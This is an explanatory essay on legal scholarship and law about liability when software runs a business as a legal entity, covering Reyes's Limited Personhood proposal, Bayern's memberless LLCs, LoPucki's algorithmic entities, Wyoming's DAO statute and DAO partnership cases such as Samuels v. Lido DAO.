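# Carla Reyes on liability and accountability when AI operates as a legal entity

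## How software came to be placed inside legal entities, 2014 to 2019

A legal person is anything the law lets hold rights and duties in its own name, such as a human being or a corporation. In the United States, a computer program is property, not a legal person, so it cannot own or sign anything for itself. Between 2014 and 2019, a few American legal scholars debated getting around this by putting a program in charge of a company or trust that already counts as a legal person, without changing the program's own legal status.

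Carla L. Reyes, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, studies businesses run partly or entirely by software. She joined the debate in 2019 with an article on trusts. Her main article, *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (2021), addresses what rights such businesses should have.

### Who pays when a business cannot

Suppose Ana and Ben each put $20,000 into a vending-machine business, and one of the machines topples onto a customer, who wins a judgment of $500,000. If they had registered a limited liability company (LLC), a business form with few mandatory rules about how its owners run it, the business would have entity status, meaning it would be a legal person separate from Ana and Ben that could own the machines, make contracts, sue and be sued. The judgment would be against the LLC. The customer could collect the company's $40,000, and Ana and Ben would normally lose only that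 investment. Leaving insurance aside, this limited liability would cost the customer $460,000.

There are two main ways past limited liability. It covers the debts of the business, not anyone's own wrongdoing, so if Ana bolted the machine down carelessly, the customer can sue her. A court can also "pierce the veil", which means disregarding the separate entity and making its owners pay. Courts do this sparingly, usually when an owner has mixed the company's money with personal money or kept the company too poor to meet foreseeable claims, and respecting the separation would reward fraud or cause injustice.

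Now suppose Ana and Ben never registered anything. People who carry on a business together for profit form a general partnership by default, whether or not they intend to, and each partner is personally liable for its debts. The customer can seek the whole shortfall from Ben's savings, even if Ben never touched the machine.

### The DAO as an accidental partnership

That default rule began to worry lawyers when people started pooling money through blockchains, which are shared ledgers kept by many computers with no central operator. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out transactions automatically when its conditions are met, and it need not be a legal contract. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group or business that manages its rules and funds largely through smart contracts, often with votes by holders of digital tokens. *If Rockefeller Were a Coder*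 (Reyes, 2019) describes the usual design, in which the DAO sells tokens for cryptocurrency, outside contractors submit proposals, the token holders vote, and the code releases money to the winning project.

The best-known example, The DAO, sold $168 million worth of tokens to investors who were to vote on which start-ups to fund. On June 17, 2016, before it had made any investments, one token holder exploited flaws in its code and took $55 million. The DAO had apparently formed no legal entity. Reyes calls it a classic case of inadvertent partnership, because the participants had contributed assets and agreed on how to manage them and share the profits. If she is right, people who thought they were buying a token had taken on unlimited personal liability for the whole venture.

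### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, had started from the other end in 2014, with the question of how a program could get a legal person to act through. His claim is deliberately thin. He means only the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and he leaves constitutional rights out of it. The program need not be intelligent either. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

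1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member, as the law calls an LLC's owners.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that governs it, under which the LLC will act as a specified program determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the machinery that the program runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, and the LLC has no members.

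Ana could do this with the vending machines. The program would set prices and pay somebody to restock, and the LLC would be the party to every contract. No one in the company could still overrule the program or rewrite the agreement.

Step four is the problem, because under the uniform act that many states have drawn on for their LLC statutes, an LLC dissolves by default after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a rule that the operating agreement may change, because the drafters listed the dissolution rules that founders cannot alter and omitted this one.

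Matthew Scherer disagreed, first in blog posts and then in a law review article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Bayern, Scherer's objection rests on how the statutes define an LLC. New York defines one as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. The statutes also refer throughout to members and managers who run the company. Scherer took this as a sign that legislators meant humans to keep ultimate control, and he thought courts would reject the contrary result as absurd.

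Bayern replied that definitions do not override a statute's operative provisions. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute provides for an LLC to continue for a time without members. Virginia allows an LLC to form without members and sets no default deadline for finding them. Even after dissolution, an LLC can still sue and hold property during a winding-up period that can last years.

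Bayern answered the charge of absurdity with a hypothetical case. An LLC controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors learn that a robot controls the owner. Bayern asked whom the LLC had wronged and what a court would order. Returning the house to the seller, who has already been paid, would make little sense.

Bayern seems to have the stronger argument on the statutory text, but his examples prove less than he needs. Legislators allowed memberless LLCs mainly as "shelf" companies, which are meant to get an owner later, and Bayern concedes that these differ from a company meant never to have one. His reply cites no court decision on a memberless LLC run by software.

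But Bayern has two fallbacks that do not depend on step four. The founder can set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both, so that each is the other's sole member. Or the founder can keep human members but make them powerless. In Bayern's example, an LLC has 1,000 scattered members, any change needs the agreement of 990, and 20 have taken a small fee to vote no every time. Only one state would need to allow such an arrangement, because other states leave a company's internal governance to the law of the state that registered it. By then, Bayern, Burri and colleagues had explored versions of the idea under German, Swiss and British law.

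Bayern focuses on what the program gains. The injured customer can still sue the LLC, and wins by default if the program fails to hire a lawyer, but collects only what the LLC holds. Veil piercing normally reaches a company's owners, and this company has none. With the paired LLCs, it would reach only another shell under the same program. The founder would still be liable for personal carelessness in building or launching the system, but the customer would have to prove negligence against someone who may have left years earlier. Bayern expressly set aside the related question of whether fraud becomes too hard to police when no human has the intent that fraud requires.

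### LoPucki's case against

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, agreed with Bayern that software could be placed inside a legal entity but thought Bayern was wrong to welcome this. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) doubted that the New York and uniform statutes allow an LLC with no members, but accepted that the paired LLCs would work. Bayern had thought corporations unusable because their directors must be natural persons, but Delaware accepted LoPucki's filing for a corporation whose charter provided for management by an LLC instead of a board.

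He calls an entity algorithmic if an algorithm controls it, which requires the algorithm to make the entity's decisions without human participation. A human may have written the program, provided that they can no longer modify it. The DAO would not qualify, because its token holders voted on investments.

Bayern had argued that such entities add little danger, because a program can already do nearly everything through one willing human collaborator. LoPucki gave three reasons for thinking that removing the human makes things worse:

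- Ruthlessness. A program has no sympathy unless someone builds it in, so it can take options at which even a very hard-hearted person would stop.
- Deterrence. The state can threaten a human controller with prison, and friends or colleagues can apply pressure. A program risks only the resources it spends.
- Copying. A program can form new entities and copy itself into them. If copies exist in three jurisdictions, a court that seizes the assets of one leaves the others running. A person who controlled all three would give the court a reason to disregard their separateness.

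The point about deterrence bears most directly on liability, and LoPucki qualifies it. He says that nobody can deter such an entity from its goals, "as distinguished from particular means of achieving them". Ordinary lawsuits could still influence a program built to make money, because it would presumably avoid methods that cost it money in damages, but they would have no effect on one built to cause harm.

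LoPucki also lists liability avoidance among the motives for creating these entities. A founder who sets a general goal, such as maximizing returns, and then gives up control may escape conviction for a crime the program later arranges, because prosecutors could not prove intent, though a lesser charge of recklessness might remain. The founder could even act through a company that dissolves after the launch. This worry requires only a program good enough to run a business and a founder who wants to avoid liability for what it does, not superhuman machines. His larger prediction, that algorithmic entities would prosper first in crime and terrorism, is much more speculative, since he supports it with reasoning about comparative advantage and hypothetical cases.

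LoPucki blamed the legal opening for algorithmic entities on competition between governments for company registrations. A business can register in one place, operate almost anywhere else, and remain under the entity law of the place that registered it. Governments earn fees from registrations, and they attract more of them by asking less of companies. In the mid-2000s these fees supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. When LoPucki wrote, most American states did not record who owned the companies they registered, so they could not tell which ones lacked a human controller. If a state banned algorithmic entities, they would re-register elsewhere without moving their operations. He concluded that only an end to the competition would work, and thought reform unlikely.

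### Reyes and the business trust

Reyes thought it was bad policy for partnership law to hold consumers who had bought a few tokens, or programmers who had given away open-source code, personally liable for a venture's debts. She doubted that Bayern's and LoPucki's structures would help many of them. Some blockchain developers dislike dealing with the state at all, and those who won't file even one form are unlikely to set up layers of companies. Registration also does little for a developer whose main fear is a lawsuit over a programming mistake, because the developer would still be liable for their own wrong.

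Her alternative was the common-law business trust. Trustees hold and manage property for the profit of beneficiaries, who own transferable certificates much like shares. An agreement creates the trust, and several states require no filing. John D. Rockefeller used the form in 1882 to combine oil companies that the corporation laws of the time kept separate. Owners handed in their stock, received one certificate for every $100 of it, and elected nine trustees to run the combined business. Morley (2016), in *The Common Law Corporation*, found that when Britain first made incorporation freely available in 1844, trusts outnumbered corporations by more than ten to one, and that only four of 882 large business trusts then chose to incorporate.

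Reyes fitted the form to three kinds of venture.

| Venture | Trust property | Trustee | Beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blockchain such as Bitcoin | The blockchain itself | Operators of the computers that validate transactions | Holders of the coins |
| A token sale through a smart contract | The assets in the smart contract | The smart contract | Token holders, including the seller if it keeps tokens |
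| A DAO | The DAO's digital assets | Managers whom the token holders elect | Token holders |

One of Reyes's examples is the Plantoid, a metal sculpture of a plant that lights up or dances when a passerby sends it cryptocurrency. Once it has enough money, its smart contracts commission an artist to build another, and the artists earn royalties from later sculptures. Partnership law might make every artist liable for the whole enterprise. Reyes instead treats the arrangement as a trust, with the smart contracts as trustee and the artists as beneficiaries.

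The beneficiaries would have limited liability, meaning they could lose only what they put in, provided they keep out of management. Under the traditional test, certificate holders who control the trustees and the business are partners, with a partner's liability. Investors in The DAO as it actually existed would be partners under this test because they chose its investments. Reyes's redesign lets ordinary token holders vote only on who the trustees are and on fundamental changes to the code. Some courts may find even that too much control, because one ruling she quotes protects holders who "have no control over the trustees", and electing trustees looks like some control.

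Trustees owe the beneficiaries the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Reyes does not discuss what they owe outsiders, such as the vending-machine customer. Traditional trust law made trustees personally liable for debts they incurred in managing the trust, unless the contract excluded it, and let them recover the money from the trust property. Human trustees of a DAO would want to know whether their state still follows this rule. Personal liability hardly makes sense when the trustee is a smart contract, because a program has no money of its own and cannot be careless in the way a person can. The customer could sue the trust, which many states treat as a separate entity, and collect from its assets, but if those fell short there might be nobody else to collect from.

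Reyes acknowledges other gaps. A trust needs an agreement, and it is unclear whether a court would accept code alone, or the paper announcing a project, as one. She suggests a written contract at the time of sale, which helps new ventures more than existing ones. Some tokens also have practical uses, such as ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, which people spend to run programs on it. If that counts as taking part in the business, the user might lose limited liability, or every holder might. Participants may also live in a dozen countries, so nobody knows which state's trust law applies or where an injured person should file suit, a problem she left for later research.

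## Reyes's 2021 proposal: the fewest rights for the most autonomous businesses

Bayern and LoPucki argued about companies that no human controls, but Reyes complained that neither had given a real example of entrepreneurs trying to create one. In *Autonomous Business Reality*, Reyes (2021) examined thirteen examples of automation in existing businesses and found that people guided even the most automated at some point. In *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, she used her classification of these businesses to work out how much legal personhood each kind should have. For those with little or no human involvement, she proposed Limited Personhood, which would let injured people sue the business but give it very few rights.

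### Sorting businesses by what they automate

Reyes distinguishes two kinds of business automation. Operational automation covers routine work, such as moving stock around a warehouse. Managerial automation covers some of the decisions and coordination that managers would otherwise handle. A business can have a lot of one and little of the other, and Reyes sorts the combinations into six categories in three groups.

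| Group | Category | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Plus business | Primarily Operationally Automated | Does routine work under ordinary managers | Amazon's warehouse robots |
| Traditional Plus business | Managerial Automation Light | Replaces some middle managers | Uber's matching of drivers and riders |
| Distributed Business Entity | Autonomous Mediating Hierarchy | Runs most operations and lets the owners manage the business directly | Dash |
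| Distributed Business Entity | Mostly Autonomous | Runs most of a business that has no owners | The Plantoid |
| Autonomous Entity | Fully Autonomous | Runs operations and management, while people maintain the code | Metronome |
| Autonomous Entity | Algorithmic Entity | Runs everything, with no human involvement after launch | None yet |

Amazon buys robots but is still an ordinary corporation with officers, a board and shareholders. Dash is a DAO that manages a cryptocurrency, worth over $1.6 billion in June 2021. It uses software to coordinate people who would otherwise need a management hierarchy, and it set up a trust in New Zealand so it could own property and make contracts. Metronome sells its own cryptocurrency, MET. Its smart contracts set the price by an auction in which the price falls until someone buys, then deliver the tokens and keep the proceeds.

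### From three groups to three kinds of personhood

In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined Personless Corporation, a widget maker that buys back all its shares, fires its employees and hands management to computers. It still enforces its contracts and supports political candidates. Reyes thought new technology had made this story nearly real, and she asked whether such a company should have the same rights as a company full of people. The Supreme Court has often justified American corporations' constitutional rights, such as free speech and equal protection, by pointing to the people who act through the corporation, but Personless Corporation has no such people.

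For each group, Reyes asks what role the software plays and why the law would treat the business as a person.

In a Traditional Plus business, the software is property. Amazon owns its robots just as it owns its packaging material, so owning them is no reason to change Amazon's legal status. The company keeps the rights that corporations have now, which Reyes calls Restricted Personhood because they are more limited than a human being's.

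In a Distributed Business Entity, people act together through software. They manage the business more directly than Amazon's shareholders manage Amazon, so Reyes thinks there is a better case for extending their rights to the business. If the business also meets the formal requirements for a corporation, it might deserve Full Personhood, with rights and responsibilities closer to a human being's.

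Reyes calls an Autonomous Entity a "hybrid social person", meaning something that people treat as a social actor although it lacks the inner qualities of a person. The idea comes largely from writing about robots and fits these businesses only loosely. Reyes concedes that nobody will relate to them as they would to a person or a pet, but argues that they would take on the social presence of corporations, which present themselves as good citizens through charity and public campaigns. Little of this is apparent in Metronome's auction. She argues more convincingly from corporate theory that an Autonomous Entity has no group of people on whose behalf it could hold rights, and that it exists as a legal person only because a state allows it to. The state can therefore decide how few rights to grant it.

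Under this scheme, a business's rights depend on how directly people act through it. They do not fall steadily with automation, since Dash is more automated than Amazon but would get more rights. The Plantoid, the sculpture that commissions its own successors, is an awkward case. Reyes groups it with Dash, but her argument for Full Personhood relies on owners who take part in management, and the Plantoid has no owner.

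### Who answers for harm

If one of Amazon's robots injures a visitor, the visitor's claim is against Amazon, whose shareholders keep their limited liability. Amazon cannot blame the robot, because the robot is its equipment. Air Canada argued that the chatbot on its website was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes the airline's argument as a predictable result of attributing independence to software, because companies will use that independence to limit their own liability. Reyes lists a car dealer's chatbot among her examples of ordinary operational automation, so her scheme points to the same result the tribunal reached.

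Reyes adds in a footnote that if automation makes ordinary companies harder to hold to account, other legal doctrines may need to change even though corporate personhood does not. She cites the law professor Mihailis Diamantis's work on corporate crime. A company is usually guilty of a crime because an employee acted with the necessary intent, so if an algorithm now does that employee's job, there may be nobody with the intent. Diamantis proposes that the law treat such algorithms as part of the company's mind. The footnote is important because, if Reyes's categories were extended to today's AI agents, the Traditional Plus group would include most of the companies that use them, and her theory of personhood changes nothing for those companies.

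A Distributed Business Entity is liable as a collective. Reyes says little about what its members would owe if it could not pay, which would depend on whether they had registered an entity or become partners by default. At one point she suggests that the technology provides limited liability, along with permanent capital and perpetual existence. Code can lock up money and keep running for years, but it cannot stop a court from ordering a token holder to pay an injured stranger. Reyes's own account of The DAO as an accidental partnership depends on courts having that power. She also asks when a person can claim to have "offloaded her duties" by relying on an AI system, but leaves the question open.

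An Autonomous Entity would answer for itself, with its developers as a possible fallback.

### How Limited Personhood would work

In *What Can Autonomous Corporations Teach Us About Legal Personhood?*, a short summary of the article, Reyes says Limited Personhood is meant to protect people from the autonomous corporation and to stop people from abusing the corporate form.

The first purpose can be met only if there is a defendant. In Reyes's example, an Autonomous Entity's widgets injure consumers. A program cannot be a party to a lawsuit, so the law treats the business as a person to the extent necessary for the consumers to sue it.

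For the second purpose, she relies on the threat of losing legal personhood. If an Autonomous Entity did too little to comply with the formal requirements of corporate law, a court might refuse to recognize it as a legal person and treat the business as the property of the developers who created it. Reyes expects this to discourage people from using such a business to shield themselves from liability for activity they expect to cause harm.

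In a 2022 post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, a research network, Reyes described the narrowest form of the status, in which policy might require that an Autonomous Entity can be sued and can contract for insurance but has no other rights. Taken literally, this would not work, because the business could not own money to pay a judgment or an insurance premium, and could not sue an insurer that refused to pay. She probably means that it would lack rights such as free speech and assumes that it could still own property and trade, but a legislature would have to make that explicit.

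Limited Personhood remains a proposal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that no AI or other autonomous system has yet received legal personhood, so there is no case showing how a court would apply the proposal.

### Ten injured customers and $200,000

Suppose an Autonomous Entity sells phone chargers and has $200,000. A faulty batch burns ten customers, who each suffer a $100,000 loss, so the claims total $1 million. For the table, suppose also that the customers prove their claims against the business wherever it counts as a legal person, that they share equally whatever they can collect, and that legal costs are zero.

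| Situation | Source of the money | Each customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Entity status, no insurance | The entity's $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Entity status, $1 million policy | The insurer | $100,000 |
| Property fallback, developers liable and able to pay | The $200,000 and $800,000 from the developers | $100,000 |
| Property fallback, developers liable but with only $300,000 of their own | The $200,000 and the developers' $300,000 | $50,000 |
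| Property fallback, developers not liable | Possibly nobody | Possibly nothing |

Without insurance, the customers would lose 80% of their money even after winning in court. If the first customers to get judgments collected in full, two would receive $100,000 each and the other eight would get nothing. If the entity had even less in its account, the right to sue would be close to worthless. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) calls damages against an AI person that owns nothing "an empty formality".

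The insurance policy solves the problem if it covers the injury. Liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended, and harm that somebody expected is what Reyes wants to deter. It is also unclear whose expectations an insurer would consider when no human runs the business.

The property fallback is harder to assess, because owning software does not by itself make a developer liable for what the software does. The customers would still have to show that a developer was negligent or is responsible under product liability law for the defective chargers. Elsewhere in the article, Reyes writes about keeping an owner liable for wrongs committed "while using the AI system". A developer who released the code years ago and takes no income from it is arguably not using it.

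A court could go further than Reyes does and decide that the charger business itself belonged to the developers. They would then be the sellers of the chargers, and several developers who carried on the business for profit might be partners. This would make recovery much easier, but the court would have to find more than that the software is their property.

The last row of the table shows the strangest result. If there is no separate entity, the $200,000 presumably belongs to the developers too. Customers who cannot establish a claim against the developers may then be unable to collect from that money, which would leave them worse off than if the court had recognized the entity. The fallback helps victims only when some other rule makes a developer liable.

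The proposal could also expose the wrong developers to personal liability. In 2019 Reyes objected to such liability for programmers who had given away open-source code. The code behind an Autonomous Entity may well come from a loose group of these programmers, and she does not explain which of them would count as the entity's owners.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

The fallback is a risk for people who get the paperwork wrong. Reyes does not list the formalities she has in mind, but registering an LLC usually takes a short form, a fee and someone to receive legal papers, and keeping it registered takes little more. By 2022 Wyoming and Tennessee had passed laws that let software-managed businesses register. A founder who expects to hurt people has a strong reason to complete these steps properly. The blockchain developers who dislike dealing with the state are more likely to miss a step,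 even if they aren't trying to escape liability.

Reyes also requires neither minimum capital nor insurance. The charger business could meet every formality with only $200 in its account. Piercing the veil would be of little use if the company has no owners to hold liable. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) mentions mandatory insurance as one way to stop AI personhood from becoming a liability loophole. Reyes's article does not rule this out.

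She does not address this objection, so the reply here is reconstructed from her text. She offers the missed formalities only as an example of a broader principle, that Limited Personhood would restrict what people may do when they create Autonomous Entities. Such a business is a legal person only because a state allows it, so the state can attach conditions, which could include minimum capital or liability insurance. If the state required insurance, a founder who launched the charger business without it would have missed a formality and would risk losing the shield. Her 2022 remark about insurance fits this reading, although she wrote only that the entity could buy insurance, not that it must.

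I find no better answer in her text, and it would improve the incentives considerably in any state that adopted it.

The amount would still have to be large enough, since a $1 million policy covers ten burned customers but not fifty. LoPucki's worry about competition between states applies here too, because a founder could register in a state with no such requirement. This would be regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing a jurisdiction or legal form to escape stricter rules elsewhere.

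### Her answer to Bayern and LoPucki

Reyes had put off taking a side between Bayern, who saw little harm in giving software a company, and LoPucki, who saw a grave danger. In 2021 she argued that they were largely describing different kinds of business. She reads Bayern as writing mainly about Distributed Business Entities, because he accepts that people may need to maintain the code or provide services such as legal work. LoPucki writes about Algorithmic Entities, which no human can modify after launch. She doubts that many of these will appear soon, because software needs regular updates and patches "that may require human activity". She cites LoPucki's own article when she warns against making rules for problems that do not exist.

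This explains only part of the disagreement. Bayern's memberless LLC, run by a program that nobody can overrule, looks more like Metronome than Dash. Reyes allows that Bayern's analysis may extend to Fully Autonomous businesses, but says that few of them exist. Bayern and LoPucki also disagreed about the same structure, the paired LLCs. Reyes summarizes LoPucki's reasons for alarm without rebutting them one by one.

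Her point about maintenance depends on the technology, and her examples were simple. In the 2022 post she noted that most DAOs run on "very passive smart contracts". The point is weaker for the AI agents of 2026, which can write, test and patch software. A business run by one agent could repair its own code or pay another agent to do so. People would still be indirectly involved. For example, a company often hosts an agent's model and can change it or cut off access. But that company may know nothing about the charger business, and an agent that runs on a downloaded model does not need such a host.

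Even when software needs human maintenance, this may not help the injured customers. A program that nobody maintains can keep operating, and injuring people, for a long time before it breaks. Someone who only installs security patches may have no say in what the business sells and no responsibility for the harm. For liability, it matters more whether someone can stop or change the business, and whether its victims can find that person.

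AI Frontiers' *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* raises the possibility that some AI-run organizations will operate entirely under pseudonyms. If the founder never registered such an organization, Limited Personhood would not give the customers a company to sue. The property fallback would require them to identify a developer, which may be difficult.

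## State DAO laws, partnership liability and the joint venture alternative, 2018 to 2025

While Reyes was working out how few rights a software-run business should have, states were passing laws that let DAOs register as companies. Vermont began in 2018 with a "blockchain-based LLC", which can put some or all of its operating rules into smart contracts with legal effect. Wyoming created an LLC designed for DAOs in 2021, and Tennessee adapted Wyoming's law in 2022 to suit the investment DAOs then in the market. Many DAOs still don't register, and plaintiffs in several lawsuits have tried to hold the people in them liable as partners. In 2025 Reyes and Christine Hurt, a colleague at Southern Methodist University, proposed that these people organize by contract instead.

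### What Wyoming asks of a DAO

The *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* took effect on July 1, 2021. It adds rules for DAOs to the state's LLC act, which still applies wherever the two do not conflict. To register, someone files articles of organization, the document that creates an LLC. The articles must declare that the company is a DAO and publicly identify any smart contract that directly runs it. The company's name must include "DAO" or "LAO", and it must keep an agent in Wyoming who can receive legal papers. A conspicuous notice must warn members that they may have fewer rights than in other LLCs. The supplement does not require the members' names.

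Unless the founders provide otherwise, members do not owe the company or each other fiduciary duties (duties of loyalty and care, like a trustee's duties to beneficiaries). They owe only good faith and fair dealing in carrying out their agreement. If the code and the articles conflict, the code prevails on most matters.

An injured outsider's claim falls under the ordinary LLC act, so it is against the company, and the members have the usual limited liability. Amendments in the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) made token buyers members by default if their tokens carry a voting or economic right, so small holders get limited liability too.

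The 2022 act also changed the legal meaning of algorithmic management. Founders originally chose between a "member managed" DAO and an "algorithmically managed" one, in which the smart contract was the manager. Now the articles must state how far software will manage the company, and the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments* explains that this can vary from one DAO to another. Software can no longer be the sole manager, because management belongs to the members, or to the members together with the smart contracts. Counsel Stack's *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-109* shows the same rule in the 2026 code.

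Two further conditions limit a DAO's autonomy. Every smart contract it uses must be changeable, a rule that at first applied only to algorithmically managed DAOs, and it must dissolve if it is no longer under the control of at least one natural person. It must also dissolve if all its members withdraw, if it no longer has a lawful purpose, or if it goes a year without approving a proposal or taking any action. Any interested party can ask a court to dissolve the company on these grounds, and the court must do so if it finds that one applies.

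### The same shield for every DAO

Reyes's Limited Personhood would reduce a company's rights as software takes over more of the work. Wyoming instead sets a minimum level of human control, below which the company must dissolve. Above that minimum, a DAO gets an ordinary LLC's rights and limited liability, whether it has thousands of active voters or one person controls it.

Reyes's Algorithmic Entity, which no human can change after launch, would not meet that minimum. It is harder to say whether her Fully Autonomous category would. People maintain Metronome's code, for example, but the supplement does not define "control", and a court might not think installing security patches counts as control.

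Dissolution might also help victims less than Reyes's fallback, in which a court treats the business as its developers' property, because the members of a dissolved LLC normally remain protected from its debts. If the charger business with $200,000 were a Wyoming DAO, its ten burned customers could have it dissolved and still collect only $20,000 each. Wyoming's DAO supplement does not require minimum capital or liability insurance.

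Wyoming's DAO supplement, including its requirement that a natural person be in control, applies only to LLCs that elect DAO status. A founder who wanted to use Bayern's paired LLCs could therefore avoid that requirement without leaving Wyoming by registering two ordinary LLCs, though the arrangement might fail for other reasons.

The requirement that code be changeable is more useful, because somebody may then be able to stop or repair a harmful program. The power to change code can also give regulators someone to hold responsible. In September 2023 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, issued an order against Deridex, a corporation that had written a trading program and then distanced itself from the program's users. The CFTC relied on Deridex's continued ability to update the code. But Wyoming's rule does not require a DAO to say who has that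 power, so a victim may know that the program can be changed without knowing whom to ask.

### Do DAOs look for weaker rules?

LoPucki predicted that states would compete for registrations by requiring less of companies. The DAO laws partly support his prediction, although the states that passed them ended up requiring more than some of their rivals.

Delaware has no DAO statute, but *The Contractarian Joint Venture* (Reyes and Hurt, 2025) reports that its LLC has become particularly popular with DAOs. The LLC does not have to name all its members in public filings, and members can set their duties to each other by contract. Texas requires an LLC to name its first managers or, if it has none, its first members. In states with such rules, some investment DAOs make a few willing people the legal members and sell everyone else tokens that carry an assigned share of those members' interests.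 This keeps the buyers' names out of the filing but gives the buyers weaker rights. Other DAOs use Cayman Islands foundations or Singapore companies.

Critics of the special laws object particularly to the requirement that a DAO publicly identify the smart contracts that manage it. Many developers consider this impractical and think it shows that legislators misunderstood the technology. The law firm Frost Brown Todd's *Wyoming Paves Way for DAO Legal Company Status* described the 2021 act as a placeholder that applied existing LLC rules with little guidance on how a DAO might differ. The critics have a good case, because an ordinary LLC gives its owners the same limited liability without the special notice, the software identifier or the need for a human in control.

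An LLC is also an awkward fit for people who maintain free software and have no business to run. In 2024 Wyoming created a form of nonprofit association for DAOs with at least 100 members. The association is a legal person separate from its members. Reyes and Hurt warn that nonprofit associations offer less certain protection in states that have no statute for them, because most of those states do not treat the association as separate from its members.

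DAOs engage in regulatory arbitrage, at least over disclosure, but that does not mean their founders are trying to leave victims unpaid. Reyes and Hurt emphasize privacy, flexible governance and the cost of complying with securities law, along with a wish to avoid personal liability. Whatever the motive, secrecy can hurt victims, because someone who cannot identify the people behind a company cannot easily sue them for their own wrongs or show that a court should pierce the veil.

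The Corporate Transparency Act was about to set a federal minimum standard of disclosure. The Act and its regulations required many small companies to tell the Treasury who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control, including people who did so through shell companies. In March 2025 the Treasury's financial crimes bureau issued an interim rule exempting all companies formed in the United States. For those companies, disclosure again depends mainly on the state in which they choose to form.

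### When a DAO registers nothing

Securities law is one reason DAOs avoid registering. Under the Supreme Court's *Howey* test, a token sale is generally an investment contract, subject to securities law, if buyers put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from other people's efforts. Developers can make the last condition harder to meet by giving tokenholders a say in management. But people who manage a business together for profit look like partners, so a DAO that tries to escape securities law this way may expose its members to unlimited liability.

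The bZx DAO offered lending and trading on borrowed money. After a hack, users sued for negligence and argued that holders of the DAO's tokens were partners. In March 2023 a federal court in San Diego refused to dismiss the case. According to *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles*, by the law firm Patton Sullivan Brodehl, the court found that the complaint adequately alleged a partnership but had not yet decided whether the allegations were true.

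In September 2022 the CFTC sued the Ooki DAO, which had taken over the bZx business, for running an unregistered trading platform. The CFTC defined the DAO as the tokenholders who had voted on how to run the software. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so the CFTC won a default judgment against the DAO itself in June 2023. The case shows that a regulator can win against an unregistered DAO, but it does not settle whether each voter would have had to pay.

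The Lido ruling examines who counts as a partner in the most depth. Lido pools customers' ether and stakes it as collateral for the right to validate Ethereum transactions and earn rewards. Customers keep 90% of the rewards, and Lido and the operators who validate the transactions get 5% each. According to the complaint, Lido's share would be about $50 million a year. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's own tokens on an exchange in 2023, sold them at a loss, and sued because the DAO had never registered them as securities. Two of the three founders lived in Cyprus and a remote Australian territory, and the third's whereabouts were apparently unknown. Samuels also sued four investment firms that had bought tokens.

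In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the motions to dismiss. The company Dolphin CL argued that Lido was autonomous software and could not be sued. Chhabria rejected this because, according to the complaint, people voted on Lido's decisions, kept its treasury and had hired more than 70 employees.

He then considered whether each firm had taken, or could take, a meaningful part in running the business:

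- Paradigm had bought 100 million tokens, a tenth of the total, and had reportedly helped guide Lido's development.
- Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million on tokens and announced that it would take part in governance.
- Dragonfly had spent $25 million, then used its votes to help approve a sale of more tokens to itself.
- Robot Ventures had bought some tokens, and the complaint showed little else.

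Chhabria dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures and let the claims against the other three firms proceed. The firms pointed out that under California law a new partner needs every existing partner's consent, whereas anyone could buy Lido's tokens. He answered that partners can change this rule by agreement, even an unspoken one, and that Lido's founders had plausibly done so by designing Lido around tradable tokens.

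| Case | Stage of the ruling | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| bZx | Court refused to dismiss, March 2023 | Tokenholders, as alleged partners |
| Ooki | Default judgment, June 2023 | The DAO, which the CFTC defined as tokenholders who had voted |
| Lido | Court refused to dismiss most claims, November 2024 | The DAO and three investors with an alleged role in governance |

Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, told The Defiant in *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* that even posting in a forum could now make a DAO member liable. That reads a lot into the ruling, since the three remaining firms had made large purchases and had some involvement in governance, and the firm that had apparently only bought tokens was no longer in the case. But Chhabria said later evidence might narrow the partnership to the founders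 or widen it to everyone who held a token, so a small holder who votes cannot be sure of avoiding liability.

Reyes and Hurt overstate the case law when they write that at least three courts have held that participants in a DAO formed a partnership. Their list includes the bZx ruling, which decided only whether a complaint was sufficient, and another in which, by their own account, the court hinted at a partnership. It also includes a 2023 ruling about Tornado Cash, a program that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments. A Texas judge found that its founders, developers and tokenholders formed an association that the Treasury could sanction, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2024 without deciding whether any such entity existed. None of these courts ordered an individual tokenholder to pay damages.

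Even so, partnership law let Samuels pursue three investment firms for the whole of any judgment against Lido and leave them to seek contributions from the other partners. He would have lost that option if Lido had registered in Wyoming.

This advantage depends on there being people to sue as partners, and a business that AI agents ran without human co-owners would have none. These cases did not involve such a business, but Chhabria's answer to Dolphin suggests the difficulty, since he relied on the voters and employees behind the software.

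### Organizing by contract alone

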